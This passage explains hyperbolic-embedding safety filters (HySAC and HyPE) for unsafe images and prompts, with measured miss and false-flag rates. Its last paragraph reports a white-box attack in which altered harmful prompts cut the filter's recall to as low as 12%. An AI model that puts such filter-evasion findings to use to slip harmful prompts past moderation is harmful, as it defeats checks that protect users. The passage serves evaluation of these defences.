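A filter can then flag anything beyond a set distance from the centre. Because every safe item should lie closer than every unsafe one, a single threshold could in principle work for both text and images, even though their embeddings are separated. Scaling the vectors to unit length would remove the information this filter uses.

As an image filter, HySAC doesn't clearly improve on a trained head such as the LAION detector. On 442 pictures, HySAC missed 6.8% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 16.5% of the safe ones. The LAION detector missed 11.0% and wrongly flagged almost none. Raising HySAC's threshold cut its wrong flags to 3.6%, but it then missed 23.1% of the unsafe pictures. These rates are approximate because they don't match the accuracies printed beside them. The safe pictures also contained no people, so wrong flags could be more common on a real platform.

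Maljkovic and colleagues built a text filter, HyPE, on the frozen HySAC encoder. It learns only one number, the radius *R* of a region around the centre that should contain most harmless prompts. If *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is the distance of harmless prompt *i* from the centre, training minimises

½*R*² + (1/(*n*ν)) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> max(0, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> − *R*)

The first term keeps the region small, the second penalises leaving harmless prompts outside it, and ν controls the balance between them. HyPE learns the radius without harmful examples, although its underlying encoder had already been trained on thousands of them.

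HyPE had 98% precision and 98% recall on ViSU's test prompts, but its encoder and radius both came from ViSU's training data. It also passed 99% of 30,000 ordinary picture captions, which is stronger evidence. In another collection, it caught only 66% of the harmful prompts. On 182 matched pairs, its recall was 93% and its precision was 68%, so it wrongly flagged about 44% of the harmless prompts. One of the harmless prompts describes a woman in red lingerie dancing with a man.

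An encoder can keep harmful inputs separable from harmless ones and still be unstable. When Maljkovic and colleagues altered harmful prompts with full knowledge of the filter, its recall fell from 99% to as little as 12%. However, they found that the prompts that got past the filter most often had lost much of their harmful meaning.
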